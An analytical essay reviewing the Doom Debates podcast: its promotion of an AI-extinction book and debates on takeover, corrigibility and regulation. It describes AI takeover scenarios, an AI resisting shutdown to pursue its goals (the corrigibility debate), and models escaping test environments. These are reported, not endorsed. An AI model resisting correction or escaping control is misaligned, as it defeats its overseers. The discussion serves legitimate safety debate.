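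Including Marcus suggested that Shapira wanted more than a gathering of supporters. Still, Marcus could be right to doubt near-term AGI and Yudkowsky could be right about what happens once it arrives, since none of the four steps in the book's argument has a date.

Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, had called the book the most important of the decade. He used his few minutes to criticise the AI companies. Shapira (2025) released the clip as *Max Tegmark Says It's Time To Protest Against AI Companies* two days after the party. In November Tegmark returned for a full debate, in which he argued for a ban on superintelligence. Yudkowsky had been warier of protest in the interview. He wanted demonstrations to be "large and lawful", and worried that movements come to enjoy marching for its own sake. His ideal outcome was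 for world leaders to read the book and agree a treaty before anyone had to march.

Shear was the more interesting guest, because he endorsed the book without accepting all of it. He co-founded the streaming site Twitch, was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, and now runs Softmax, a company working on alignment. He had praised Yudkowsky and Soares for explaining "why our current path toward ever-more-powerful AIs is extremely dangerous". That endorses their diagnosis but leaves room for a different path, which Shear hopes Softmax will find. Shapira had criticised Shear's plan in a reaction episode in June. He linked to that criticism when he released their conversation from the party, *Ex-OpenAI CEO Says AI Labs Are Making a HUGE Mistake* (Shapira, 2025), and said he still wasn't convinced that the plan would work. This was one of the better moments of the campaign, because Shapira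 made use of a prominent supporter while telling viewers where to find the case against him.

### A quarrel with friends

In her talk at the party, Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, criticized the people who should have been the book's natural supporters. She said that AI safety insiders care more about their reputation in tech circles than about lowering the risk. Shapira released the talk on *Doom Debates* on 11 November.

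She and Shapira expanded on this in Doom Debates' *Are We A Circular Firing Squad?* (2025), which came out on 27 September. At two hours and 42 minutes, it was longer than the Yudkowsky interview. They went through the reviews, spending 22 minutes on the one by Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with charity. They then spent about an hour on LessWrong. Shapira complained that Yudkowsky could get on the New York Times list but not to the top of the forum he had founded. He thought this reluctance to show support helped explain why people with a P(Doom) above 10% join AI companies instead of campaigns to pause them.

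Shapira's evidence was weak. He compared the 83 points that LessWrong users gave his Yudkowsky interview with the 152 they gave a "tentatively supportive" review of the book by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. A commenter on the interview replied that 83 points from 41 votes was a good score, that posts linking to other sites usually get fewer points, and that podcast fans don't need LessWrong to find podcasts. The site's managers gave a more basic answer, which Shapira recalled in 2026 in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. They said the book was great and LessWrong users were interested in it, but the site exists to bring out new information, not to promote things.

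Elmore recalled a "suspicious missing mood" in the same weeks. PauseAI US had held launch events in about four American cities, by her account without help from MIRI, while people who had worried about AI for years grumbled that Yudkowsky hadn't made the case the right way. She has a point about anyone who agreed with the book and kept quiet for the sake of appearances. But some reviewers had real objections, and publishing them isn't a betrayal. Elmore's account of the insiders also relies heavily on their motives. Twelve days before the episode, Shapira had asked Yudkowsky whether to take seriously a list of reasons from someone who had chosen the conclusion first. Yudkowsky said yes, because a society that dismisses arguments over suspected motives won't get far in its public debates.

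It was also somewhat inconsistent for Shapira, who hosts a debate show, to ask a discussion forum to unite behind the book. He answered that no other community was close enough to MIRI to play that role. He may be right, but the book sold well anyway, and in 2026 he conceded that it had reached the mainstream without that kind of support.

### Taking the book to strangers

In October Shapira tried audiences newer to the subject. He and Wes Roth and Dylan Curious, who present AI news on YouTube, appeared on each other's shows, and Doom Debates (2025) released its episode on 2 October. Reactions to the book took about five of the 64 minutes, and Shapira's proposal for a treaty and an argument about how to enforce it took eight. The rest covered other news, including hunger strikes over AGI and a test of whether robots would turn violent.

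Two days later, the show released a 23-minute film in which Shapira's team took the book onto the street and asked passers-by about AI doom. Shapira promised reactions from "a representative slice of America", but the film shows only people the crew happened to meet and kept in the edit. The idea of asking the public follows from Yudkowsky's remark in the interview that he had expected ordinary people to be even less sensible about AI than the academics and executives he was used to, but found after ChatGPT that they were often wiser. A before-and-after survey, like those the Existential Risk Observatory runs, would have been a better test of whether the book changes their minds.

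Robert Wright, who writes about evolution and religion, offered more resistance. He questioned Shapira on his Nonzero podcast on 15 October, and Shapira released the conversation eight days later as Doom Debates' *Robert Wright Interrogates the Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Doom Position* (2025). This time Shapira had to defend Yudkowsky's position, and he jokingly called himself a "stochastic parrot" for it. The longest segment in the episode guide from NonZero Newsletter (2025), at almost twelve minutes, is about the evolutionary analogy.

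It is reasonable to question the analogy with evolution, because an AI company can test a model, dislike the result and train it again, and natural selection has no such step. Shapira's defence of the Yudkowskian view included what he calls the "first try" problem. He argues that companies can correct an AI that is too weak to resist, but that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would not allow a second attempt. If he is right, the analogy matters less than it seems, because the main question is whether what companies learn from correcting weak systems will still hold for strong ones, and evolution provides little evidence about that.

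Wright also asked whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries about AI. Shapira addressed a similar question in an interview with the podcaster Donal O'Doherty, which he released on 5 November. He said that dangers such as terrorism and arms races matter during the few years before AI surpasses people, and become less relevant once people have lost power. His argument depends on how soon AI surpasses people. On Benson-Tilsen's timeline that would take decades, and the other worries would deserve much more of the show's attention.

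### Did the campaign sell books?

No sales figures connect the campaign to the bestseller list. Shapira asked viewers to buy the book in launch week, and it became a bestseller soon afterwards, but Yudkowsky and Soares were also getting publicity from much larger programmes. For example, Harris (2025) had both of them on his podcast on publication day, in the episode *Can We Survive AI?*

A rough calculation suggests that the show's direct contribution was small. In early 2026, Shapira gave a figure of 2,000 watch hours per video, which would mean about 4,000 viewers if each watched for half an hour. Siliconversations got at least 2.5% of its viewers to send an email, which is free. At the same rate, an episode of Doom Debates would sell about 100 copies of the book, some of them to people who would have bought it anyway. A New York Times bestseller usually needs several thousand sales in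 a week. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of three, since Shapira's viewers are unusually committed, and it leaves out anyone those viewers persuaded.

The evidence that the book itself influenced people is better. Elmore said in 2026 that she still heard every day of people coming to PauseAI because they had read it, and she thought it had clearly affected Senator Bernie Sanders, who has taken up the issue in Congress. She credited the book and did not mention the launch party.

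## What did the debates turn on, and did anyone change their mind?

For most of the book campaign, Shapira appeared with people who already agreed with him. His debates test the case for doom better, because the guest chooses which part of it to attack. In July 2025 Shapira told The Bayesian Conspiracy that his most watched episode was with Mike Israetel and his favourite was with David Duvenaud. Israetel thinks a superintelligence would leave people alone, while Duvenaud thinks people could lose everything even to obedient machines.

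### Would it keep us around to study?

Israetel, an exercise scientist with a big social media following, debated Shapira on 8 May for two and a quarter hours. In *Mike Israetel vs. Liron Shapira*, Shapira (2025) introduced him as a "low-P(doom) AI futurist" without giving a figure for his P(doom). They spent about four minutes on AGI timelines and 21 on what an evil AI might do, so the date of AGI was not their main subject.

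Israetel got off the Doom Train at claim 10, rejecting the idea that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would not spare humanity. Two months later, in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira retold Israetel's argument to a student, Liam Robins. Israetel had argued that even an AI that cared only about its own survival would want to study people, so it wouldn't disturb a planet with eight billion of them. The argument has some merit, because killing everyone can't be undone, and a cautious AI might wait until it was sure it had nothing left to learn.

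Shapira flatly rejects the argument, and his case is stronger. An AI that wanted to study humans could keep a few thousand of them. One that cared only about survival would also have a strong reason to remove the one species able to build a rival. Israetel's argument requires the AI to value people living freely, and an interest in data doesn't imply that. An AI's dependence on human workers and factories would protect people for a while whatever it wanted, but it is still unclear how long that dependence would last. Doom Debates lists a second debate between the two on 12 May 2026, so the first evidently didn't settle the matter.

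### Doom with obedient machines

Duvenaud is a computer science professor at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic that tested whether the company's models were aligned. His episode, *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)*, came out on 18 April 2025. He didn't get off the train at any stop, and Shapira likes to say that a professor has checked the stops. Duvenaud's own contribution concerns claim 9, that solving alignment would not bring peace. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper he co-wrote, argues that humans could lose control of the future even if every AI did what its operators wanted.

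He explained to the interviewer Rob Wiblin part of how this could happen without any AI rebelling. Once nobody needs human labour, people live on a basic income from the state. They can get richer only by persuading the government to pay their group more, so many become full-time activists. Meanwhile, the resources that keep one person alive could run perhaps millions of virtual beings that are more sympathetic than people and morally better, so spending those resources on a "legacy human" begins to look irresponsible.

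Robins gave the show's best reply to Duvenaud's argument, though not to Duvenaud himself. He put an 80% chance on solved alignment bringing peace, because the first superintelligence could watch over everyone and step in whenever one person's AI harmed somebody else. Shapira found that plausible if the superintelligence served everybody, but feared that a country slightly ahead would ask its AI to seize permanent control. Robins's arrangement would stop people from attacking one another, but it would also leave them dependent on whoever ran the superintelligence, which is what worries Duvenaud.

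Shapira fears that uncontrollable AI will arrive before gradual disempowerment has time to happen. He told Robins that he didn't think humanity would even "get to fail in this cool way". Shapira's and Duvenaud's high estimates therefore support each other less than they seem to, because they partly concern different catastrophes. Duvenaud's figure also covers more than extinction. In August he gave a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values would be destroyed by 2100.

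### Can defence keep up?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, came on the show on 12 August with a P(Doom) of 8–12%. He advocates "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as cybersecurity and pandemic defences, so that no single government or company needs the power to police everyone else.

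Whether this can work against superintelligence depends on how fast the leading AI pulls ahead. Buterin set out the possibilities in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. If every AI grows exponentially, the balance of power between them stays the same. If growth is faster than that, a small lead widens. For example, if two systems start at sizes 1.1 and 1, and each grows at a rate equal to the square of its size, the larger one will be at 110 when the smaller one reaches 10, so a 10% lead becomes an elevenfold one. In the worst case, a single discovery, such as nanotechnology, lets whoever makes it find all the other improvements and take over before anyone catches up.

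Buterin's hope for defence therefore depends on rejecting claim 6, that capabilities will rise too fast for people to manage, though he still puts the odds of doom at 8–12%. Shapira expects an explosion in capabilities lasting days, which is close to Buterin's worst case and would leave defenders no time. Neither can show how fast capabilities will rise, and *AI 2027* leaves much the same question open. According to Bitcoinist, Buterin wrote in January 2025 that superintelligence could be as little as five years away and that accelerating good technology would not be enough. He also wanted liability rules and regulation, so he and Shapira disagree more about the odds of doom than about whether to restrain AI at all.

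### A ban or a licence?

On 21 November Max Tegmark debated Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Shapira only moderated this debate. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had called for prohibiting superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely. That proposal resembles the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, with conditions for ending it.

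Ball first objected that a law would have to define superintelligence and would end up banning good things. He described an AI that had largely solved mathematics, compressed decades of science into a few years, and was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected it by about 2030 and didn't think it would be dangerous in the way Tegmark feared. He also argued that researchers can't tell whether a system is safe without building at least big parts of it, so a ban would need an exception for some approved group, which would have a monopoly.

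In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. He said it could work the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. The company would have to show independent experts that its product wouldn't cause specified harms, such as helping terrorists make bioweapons or overthrowing the government. He also used nuclear power as a model, where he said a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building.

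His main example was thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that he said had caused over 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. In fact, it harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them American, because the FDA refused to approve it. The true story supports his point better, but neither Ball nor Shapira corrected him.

Ball thought the comparison with medicines failed for another reason. Aircraft regulators check specific claims about parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, but nobody has a list of such claims for a machine that can do almost anything. A regulator for such a machine would need very broad powers, he argued, and people whose jobs or businesses AI threatened would use those powers to block AI, whatever the law originally said. He preferred to rely on the courts and checks at physical chokepoints, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

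Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded that lawsuits don't help in that case, and that they deal badly in general with rare disasters too big for any company to pay for. Screening DNA orders is a sensible answer to bioweapons, but it does nothing about an AI that escapes control. Ball replied that OpenAI or Google wouldn't release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide wouldn't have released their drug either if they had known the harm it would cause.

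Ball and Tegmark came closest to agreeing on a thought experiment of Ball's, in which the Supreme Court would vote on each new model based solely on whether it would probably take over the world. Ball wouldn't support such a law, but he wouldn't worry much about the result because he expected the justices to approve a useful model unanimously. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one "very light" requirement, a quantitative case that the model would not overthrow the government.

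That seemingly light requirement would amount to the ban, because no company could pass Tegmark's test for a superintelligence today. Moments after describing it, he cited his own paper, which estimated that a popular plan for controlling superintelligence would fail 92% of the time in the paper's most optimistic scenario. Ball noticed some of this, remarking at the end that Tegmark hadn't spent much time defending the original statement.

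Shapira also asked Ball and Tegmark for their P(Doom). Ball put the chance that AI takes over *and* kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark said he was "definitely over 90%" sure that humans would lose control if nothing like an FDA for AI existed. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Tegmark's covered any loss of control and assumed no regulation. He said he was quite optimistic because he expected governments to step in. Shapira misstated Ball's number as 0.1%, ten times too high, both in the debate and in his summing-up.

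After the guests had gone, Shapira told viewers that their policies were "totally downstream" of these probabilities and would be very similar if their estimates met at around 25% or 40%. I doubt this holds for Ball, who thought a licensing regime might make AI less safe. He feared a tyranny in which a small group controlled the technology and a large underclass had no power, and he thought licensing made that much more likely. Someone with those beliefs could raise his P(Doom) a lot and still oppose Tegmark's regulator.

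### Two pessimists on obedience

A week earlier, on 14 November, Doom Debates released *The AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), between Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, and Jeremy Gillen, who used to work there. Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Both men see superintelligence as an imminent extinction threat, but they disagreed about what to do.

Harms wants to make corrigibility the AI's only goal. An AI with any other goal has a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't achieve that goal once it is off, and Harms hopes that removing the competing goals removes the resistance. Gillen doubted that this would produce better behaviour on an early enough try. This is the "first try" problem that Shapira raised with Robert Wright, applied to obedience. Harms acknowledges the danger, warning Shapira in the preview of *AI Corrigibility Debate* that if you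 mess up badly, "this thing goes and eats you and your whole family".

Experiments on weaker models could narrow the disagreement, but hardly any exist. In another interview, Harms told Wiblin that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal and asked for collaborators. Even good results would not resolve Gillen's main doubt, because they would come from systems too weak to resist.

### The student who moved

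Robins, a maths student at George Washington University, is the best-documented case of a guest changing his mind. In the episode of 15 July, he gave a probability of getting off at each stop. Multiplying through his figures for the first ten stops would leave a P(Doom) of about 4%, but Robins combined them in a flowchart and reached 38%. He then applied three discounts that lowered his estimate to 3%, including one from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events.

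| | At the start | End of the episode | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the Doom Train | 38% | 38% | 42% |
| Past predictions of doom have failed | × 0.75 | × 0.8 | Dropped |
| Superforecasters expect no catastrophe | × 0.2 | × 0.4 | 60% weight |
| Company and government insiders seem calm | × 0.6 | × 0.7 | Dropped |
| Overall P(Doom) | 3% | 8% | 17% |

Shapira attacked the discounts one at a time. He said people in a world about to end would also see that it had never ended before, so humanity's survival so far doesn't help us tell whether ours is about to end. Robins agreed that arguing from past survival wasn't proper Bayesian reasoning. Robins also relied on a 2023 study in which superforecasters gave an average estimate of 0.12%. Shapira answered that Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, had put the chance of AI catastrophe at 32%. He had also heard that many of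 the very low estimates dated from before ChatGPT.

The argument about insiders was weaker, though Robins said it moved him towards doom. Shapira read out endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* from former officials, including R.P. Eddy, once a director at the White House National Security Council. But publishers collect endorsements to sell books, and in another that Shapira read out, the endorser told readers they needn't agree with the book's predictions. Robins had asked about people who currently have access to secret information, and a former official's praise is weak evidence about them.

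Both men also made arithmetic mistakes. Robins called his discounts Bayes factors, which multiply the odds, as Shapira explained on air, but Robins multiplied the probability. Applied to the odds, the same discounts would have taken him from about 5% to about 12%. Shapira then likened the jump from 3% to 8% to one from 50% to more than 90%, but multiplying the odds by the same factor would raise 50% to about 74%.

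Their ten-minute discussion of whether intelligence brings moral goodness did not change the final number. Robins said that Shapira could plausibly argue him down from 30% to 20% or even 15% on that claim, but he wanted to hear from a supporter of it first and left it out of the new calculation. His gut feeling stayed at about 5%. He had made a bigger change before the recording, when he cut his estimate of the chance that AI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15% after reading Anthropic's research on agentic misalignment.

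Robins's later account is more persuasive evidence that he changed his mind than the new number at the end of the show. In August 2026, Robins (2026) reported in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* that most of his increase came from abandoning or weakening the discounts. He now rejected the discount about past predictions for essentially the reason Shapira had given. He called his trust in silent insiders "incredibly politically naive" and added that they were no longer silent. Over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement in July asking the US government to help pace progress.

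Robins still lowered his estimate because of superforecasters. In a survey from May and June 2026, their median chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%. He gave that figure 60% of the weight and his own 42.22% the rest, which makes 17.42%. He admitted that the 60% was largely arbitrary. He had also become more hopeful on one point, because AI incidents short of catastrophe were making companies and officials pay attention. But those incidents count against Ball's reassurance about releases, because models broke out of their test environments and did damage without anyone choosing to release them.

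### "Swayed"

The evidence that Michael Levitt, a Stanford biologist who won the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, changed his mind is much weaker. In *Nobel Prizewinner SWAYED by My AI Doom Argument*, Shapira (2025) wrote on 5 December that Levitt arrived as an optimist, admitted he hadn't thought of the counterarguments, and updated his beliefs "in realtime". The description doesn't give Levitt's P(Doom) before or after. According to the episode guide, Shapira presented the doom argument at 23 minutes and asked for a P(Doom) at 34, but measuring a change would require asking before the argument as well.

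Levitt's later comments don't show whether the debate swayed him. He told Grove (2026), in *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, that he had always been enthusiastic about AI and had been "completely blown away in the past year". That is consistent with his being swayed, since the argument for doom assumes that AI will become extremely capable, but also with a polite hour of conversation whose effect didn't last.

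Both cases are exceptions by Shapira's own account. His July conversation with The Bayesian Conspiracy included a segment on why guests never change their minds, "and the one who did". He told Robins that this was probably the first time in the show's first year that a guest had agreed to a significant update. The economics writer Noah Smith may be a third case. When he came back in March 2026, his P(Doom) was about ten times higher than in his December debate, but a lot had happened in AI in those three months.

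The debates could still be useful. Ball came as a policy expert with a published position, and such people have more to lose by conceding in public. Levitt, by Shapira's account, was hearing the counterarguments for the first time, and most of the public would be too. The debates could influence viewers more than guests, but it would take a survey to find out.

### Opponent, moderator and editor

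Shapira usually moderates the conversation while arguing against his guest, and he writes the episode's title afterwards. He also chooses whom to invite, but about one in ten of his public invitations succeeds, so the lineup depends largely on who accepts. The people he most wants to question are mostly absent, so a viewer can't infer from his debates that the AI companies have no better answers than his guests gave.

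Shapira argues that a friendly interviewer never finds out what a guest's position rests on, and the debates partly support him. The AI Action Plan didn't mention superintelligence, and Shapira had to ask one of its main writers to learn that they put the risk of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at about one in 10,000. Robins's 3% would have sounded like a mild version of Shapira's view in an ordinary interview. Under questioning, it turned out to be a 38% estimate that Robins had lowered out of deference to others.

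Shapira also draws a conclusion that the debates don't support. He told Robins that intelligent sceptics such as Robin Hanson and Gary Marcus reject doom for reasons that "don't even line up", whereas experts agree on why vaccines work. But if catastrophe needs several things to go wrong, different people will naturally doubt different ones, and their doubts can combine into a stronger case against doom. The pessimists also disagree with one another. Duvenaud and Shapira fear different disasters, and Harms and Gillen disagree about the remedy.

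Shapira is open about using his guests' standing. When someone like Duvenaud endorses the argument, Shapira calls it "borrowed credibility", because the words came from the professor and he is "just the host". It is fair to want this from a guest, but it is an advocate's aim and fits poorly with a moderator's job. However, the uncorrected mistakes don't all favour one side. Tegmark's thalidomide figure helped the case for regulation, while a misquotation made Ball sound less dismissive of the risk than he was.

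Outside opinion is mostly favourable, but it comes mostly from people with some connection to the show. Robins called it one of the best places online for high-quality discussion of AI extinction risk. Wright introduced its host, Shapira, in *I'm Watching AI Take Everyone's Job* as the man behind the "highly regarded" podcast, though such praise is usual when introducing a guest. Nathan Labenz endorsed the show more practically by rebroadcasting the Tegmark–Ball debate on his own podcast, Cognitive Revolution, as *Superintelligence*.

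Smith was the harshest critic. When he returned, he accused Shapira of failing and "not taking a hard look at why". He also said that arguing as if in a LessWrong discussion "anti-works". His complaint about persuasion is a serious criticism of a show whose first aim is to make the public more worried, though a debate can be worth hearing even if it persuades few people.

Liv Boeree, whom Shapira had advertised for the launch party, has tried another format in *Anti-Debate*. Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo first argued about regulation in the usual way. Each then had to make the best case for the other's view and attack his own, and then they looked for a solution together. If the November debate had included such a round, Tegmark would have had to explain how his regulator might be captured, and Ball would have had to explain what happens when a company misjudges its model.
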